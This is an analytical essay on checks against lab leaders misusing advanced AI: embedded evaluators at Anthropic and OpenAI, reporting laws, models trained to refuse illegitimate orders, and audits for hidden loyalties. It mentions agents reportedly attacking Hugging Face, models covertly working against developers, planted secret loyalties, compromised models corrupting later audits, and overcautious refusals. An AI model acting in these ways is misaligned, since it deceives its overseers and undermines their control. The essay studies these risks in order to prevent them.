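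If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI explains 0.8 of that increase, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of Anthropic's current progress. The staff's hold over the leaders depends on what the lab could do if they stopped working, but METR compared two periods in which researchers were at work, so this figure is not a value of a in the formula above. A lab might be twice as fast with AI and still be helpless without its engineers. No lab appears to have published an estimate of how its research would fare in a walkout.

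Other figures come closer to measuring replacement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that an unreleased system Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The rise suggests that λ is growing, although the score is not the percentage of researchers Anthropic could do without. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its Claude models could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Trends like this can slow, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

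### Evaluators inside the labs

In Boix and Svolik's model, a council restrains a ruler only if his allies can see that he is cheating and can remove him for it. Anything that replaces the engineers' check has to meet both conditions.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss a chief executive's misuse of an internal model, which might never be released.

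Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

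METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had weaker terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the evaluators say it cut more than half of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the evidence for METR's conclusions on trust.

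Outsiders with access have already found problems that the public could not have seen. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR thought the evidence inadequate, but it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

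In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same kind of advantage over the public that Boix and Svolik's ruler, who alone knows the state of his finances, has over his allies, although its public and private versions differed more in emphasis than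 in substance.

It is less clear who could act on a worse discovery. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a US bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop a practice and can remove its executives. METR can only publish, and the leaders it examines decided to let it in. If they withdrew its access, that would at least publicly warn every employee and regulator at the same time, which could help staff act together if the company still needed them. Congress could do more. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which could bring the redacted evidence before people who can make laws.

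### OpenAI's narrower terms

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but these give the evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves each person and decides whether to grant any request for more access.

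Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones an executive could most easily restrict to a few people. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Foundation can halt a model's release. But that power is of limited use against an executive who doesn't intend to release the model.

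Employees worried about their leaders would also find it hard to alert the public through an evaluator. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules may protect the company from rumours, but they also give its leaders advance notice of complaints about them.

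Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he does not think it meets Altman's promise.

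The evaluators are mostly looking for misaligned models rather than disloyal leaders. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could pass such a test if the evaluators took the chief executive's intentions to be the company's. Apollo might still find signs of tampering, since it has access to training data and earlier versions of models. But to find a disloyal leader, evaluators would also need to know who ordered each change to the training, and why.

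### Reports that the leaders write

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require labs to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Delaney and colleagues note that the labs must also send reports on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have to describe how they use a model, including to develop or check other models. Over time, a regulator could use such descriptions to see how much of a lab's research still involves people.

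A report is most useful for detecting staff misconduct that the leaders want to prevent. An honest company can easily describe its vetting, access levels and monitoring, as Delaney and colleagues recommend, but a chief executive could leave out a private project, and the regulator would learn of it only if an employee or an evaluator reported it.

Reporting delays are also a problem. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. If a lab reports every three months and publishes each report a month after its cut-off date, a project that starts just after a cut-off may not appear in a report for about four months. A lab working at twice its former pace would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in eight months.

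Regulators have powers that evaluators lack. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can sue over them. The fine would be trivial for a large lab, but a lawsuit could force executives to produce documents and testify, which might worry them more.

### Models that refuse their own leaders

General Rachid Ammar refused to help the Tunisian police in 2011, which helped end Ben Ali's rule. If AI does the work of soldiers and engineers, somebody has to decide whether it should be able to refuse too.

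Forethought recommends that labs train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a lab's security or plant a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties need a separate rule because planting one may not be illegal. Anthropic partly does this in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

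A refusal meets both of Boix and Svolik's conditions, since the model that detects the misuse also withholds its labour. Forethought would also have models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. That would restore a risk similar to that of asking an engineer, who might refuse and then tell a colleague.

But a leader who controls a model's training can train the refusal away, and may not need to, because labs already have versions without the usual safety filters. Forethought suggests that labs should require several people to approve access to such versions, or avoid training them. However, researchers often retrain models in their ordinary work, and any retraining could weaken the refusal, accidentally or deliberately.

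It is also difficult to write a rule that would stop a coup without blocking much else. Lobbying is legal, and a request to plan a campaign may look the same whether or not it is part of a plot. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about which orders are lawful. A model that refused too readily would cost the lab money and give its leaders a respectable reason to relax the rule, but a model given too much discretion might disobey leaders who were acting properly. Forethought therefore wants labs to review usage records across many sessions, which may reveal a pattern when a single request is ambiguous.

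### Looking for a secret loyalty

Forethought's other recommendation for models is an "alignment audit", an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought wants auditors to build on the work of Samuel Marks and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

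The experiment is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but the hidden objective was simpler than a secret loyalty would be, and nobody tried to obstruct the investigation. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, the code and its change history, because traces of tampering may be easier to find there than in the model's behaviour. OpenAI's evaluators get some of these materials. Auditors may also need AI tools nearly as good as the lab's own, or a leader with exclusive access to the lab's tools could hide a loyalty in ways the auditors don't understand.

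Repeated audits add less protection when a compromised model can influence later ones. Suppose each audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty. If three generations of models were audited independently, only about 6 per cent of loyalties would escape all three audits. But a compromised first generation could help write the code, choose the training data and even run the audit for the second, so the real chance of escape could be much closer to 40 per cent. The earliest audits therefore matter most, and auditors should not rely on the lab's own models to run them.

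Prevention may be easier than detection. A lab can give different teams control of different stages of training and have several people review all the code. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several safe places. The fingerprint reveals later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone planted during training.

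An audit's findings may also go to the wrong people. If an internal team finds a secret loyalty in a model and reports it only to the chief executive who had it put there, the executive can use the report to hide it better. A regulator, customer or board committee that receives the findings can refuse the model. A defence ministry, for example, could decline to buy it, and Forethought recommends that governments get military AI from several independent providers so that they can turn one down and still have others.

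### Narrow access or shared power

Restricting access to a model makes theft by staff less likely but misconduct by leaders easier to hide. Suppose each person with access again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the model in a given year, but also a 2 per cent chance of noticing and reporting an executive's misuse of it. If they all act independently, giving more people access raises the chance that at least one is willing to steal the model and lowers the chance that nobody reports the misuse.

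| People with access | At least one is willing to steal the model | Nobody reports the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 82% |
| 50 | 5% | 36% |
| 100 | 10% | 13% |
| 500 | 39% | Less than 0.01% |

No number in the table makes both risks small. The lab can do better if it lets ten people copy the weights and 500 see how everyone, including the executives, uses the model. On the same assumptions, the chance that any of the ten is willing to steal the weights is 1 per cent, and an executive who misuses the model almost certainly gets caught. Real employees don't act independently, especially if the executive hired them, but letting more people see the records is still the easiest way to reduce the conflict between the two risks.

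That solution works less well when the danger lies in using the model at all. Forethought compares the risk of a coup with the risk that terrorists or hostile states will get a dangerous capability, and concludes that the worst outcome is for only one actor to have the capability. If nobody is supposed to have it, the guardrails must be very strong, or one person may bypass them and become that single actor. Forethought would share most strategic capabilities widely but give powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems.

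Anthropic did much the same with Project Glasswing, which let partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. Supporters see this as a useful precedent. Critics point out that Anthropic alone decided which companies were important enough to protect. A government that depends on a foreign company for tools to defend its country's networks may also see this as a matter of sovereignty.

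Both sides have a point, because Anthropic shared the use of the model through Glasswing but kept the decision about who could use it. In Boix and Svolik's terms, access is a reward that the ruler can withdraw. A partner that relies on Mythos to protect its customers has a reason not to offend Anthropic, so having many partners doesn't necessarily limit the company much. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used access to pressure partners. It could reduce suspicion by letting an independent body choose the partners, or by guaranteeing them access for a fixed period.

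Handing the decision to a government would not remove the problem, since heads of state are also among the likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup, according to Forethought. Forethought recommends that if a government centralises AI development, several bodies, including legislative committees and courts, oversee the project. A single project might protect its weights better than several competing companies could, but no rival lab would have comparable tools to audit its models.

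Other developers catch up over time, which limits some of the danger. As long as open models are only a few months behind, a leader should have exclusive use of a capability only briefly. But if AI doubles the pace of research, a leader can do as much research in a four-month lead as it used to do in eight months. The public can also measure the lead only for models it knows about. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons why Anthropic might hold back Model 2, including that releasing it could be too dangerous or could help competitors. The same reasons would justify keeping an even more capable model inside the company for longer, where fewer people could check what its leaders did with it.
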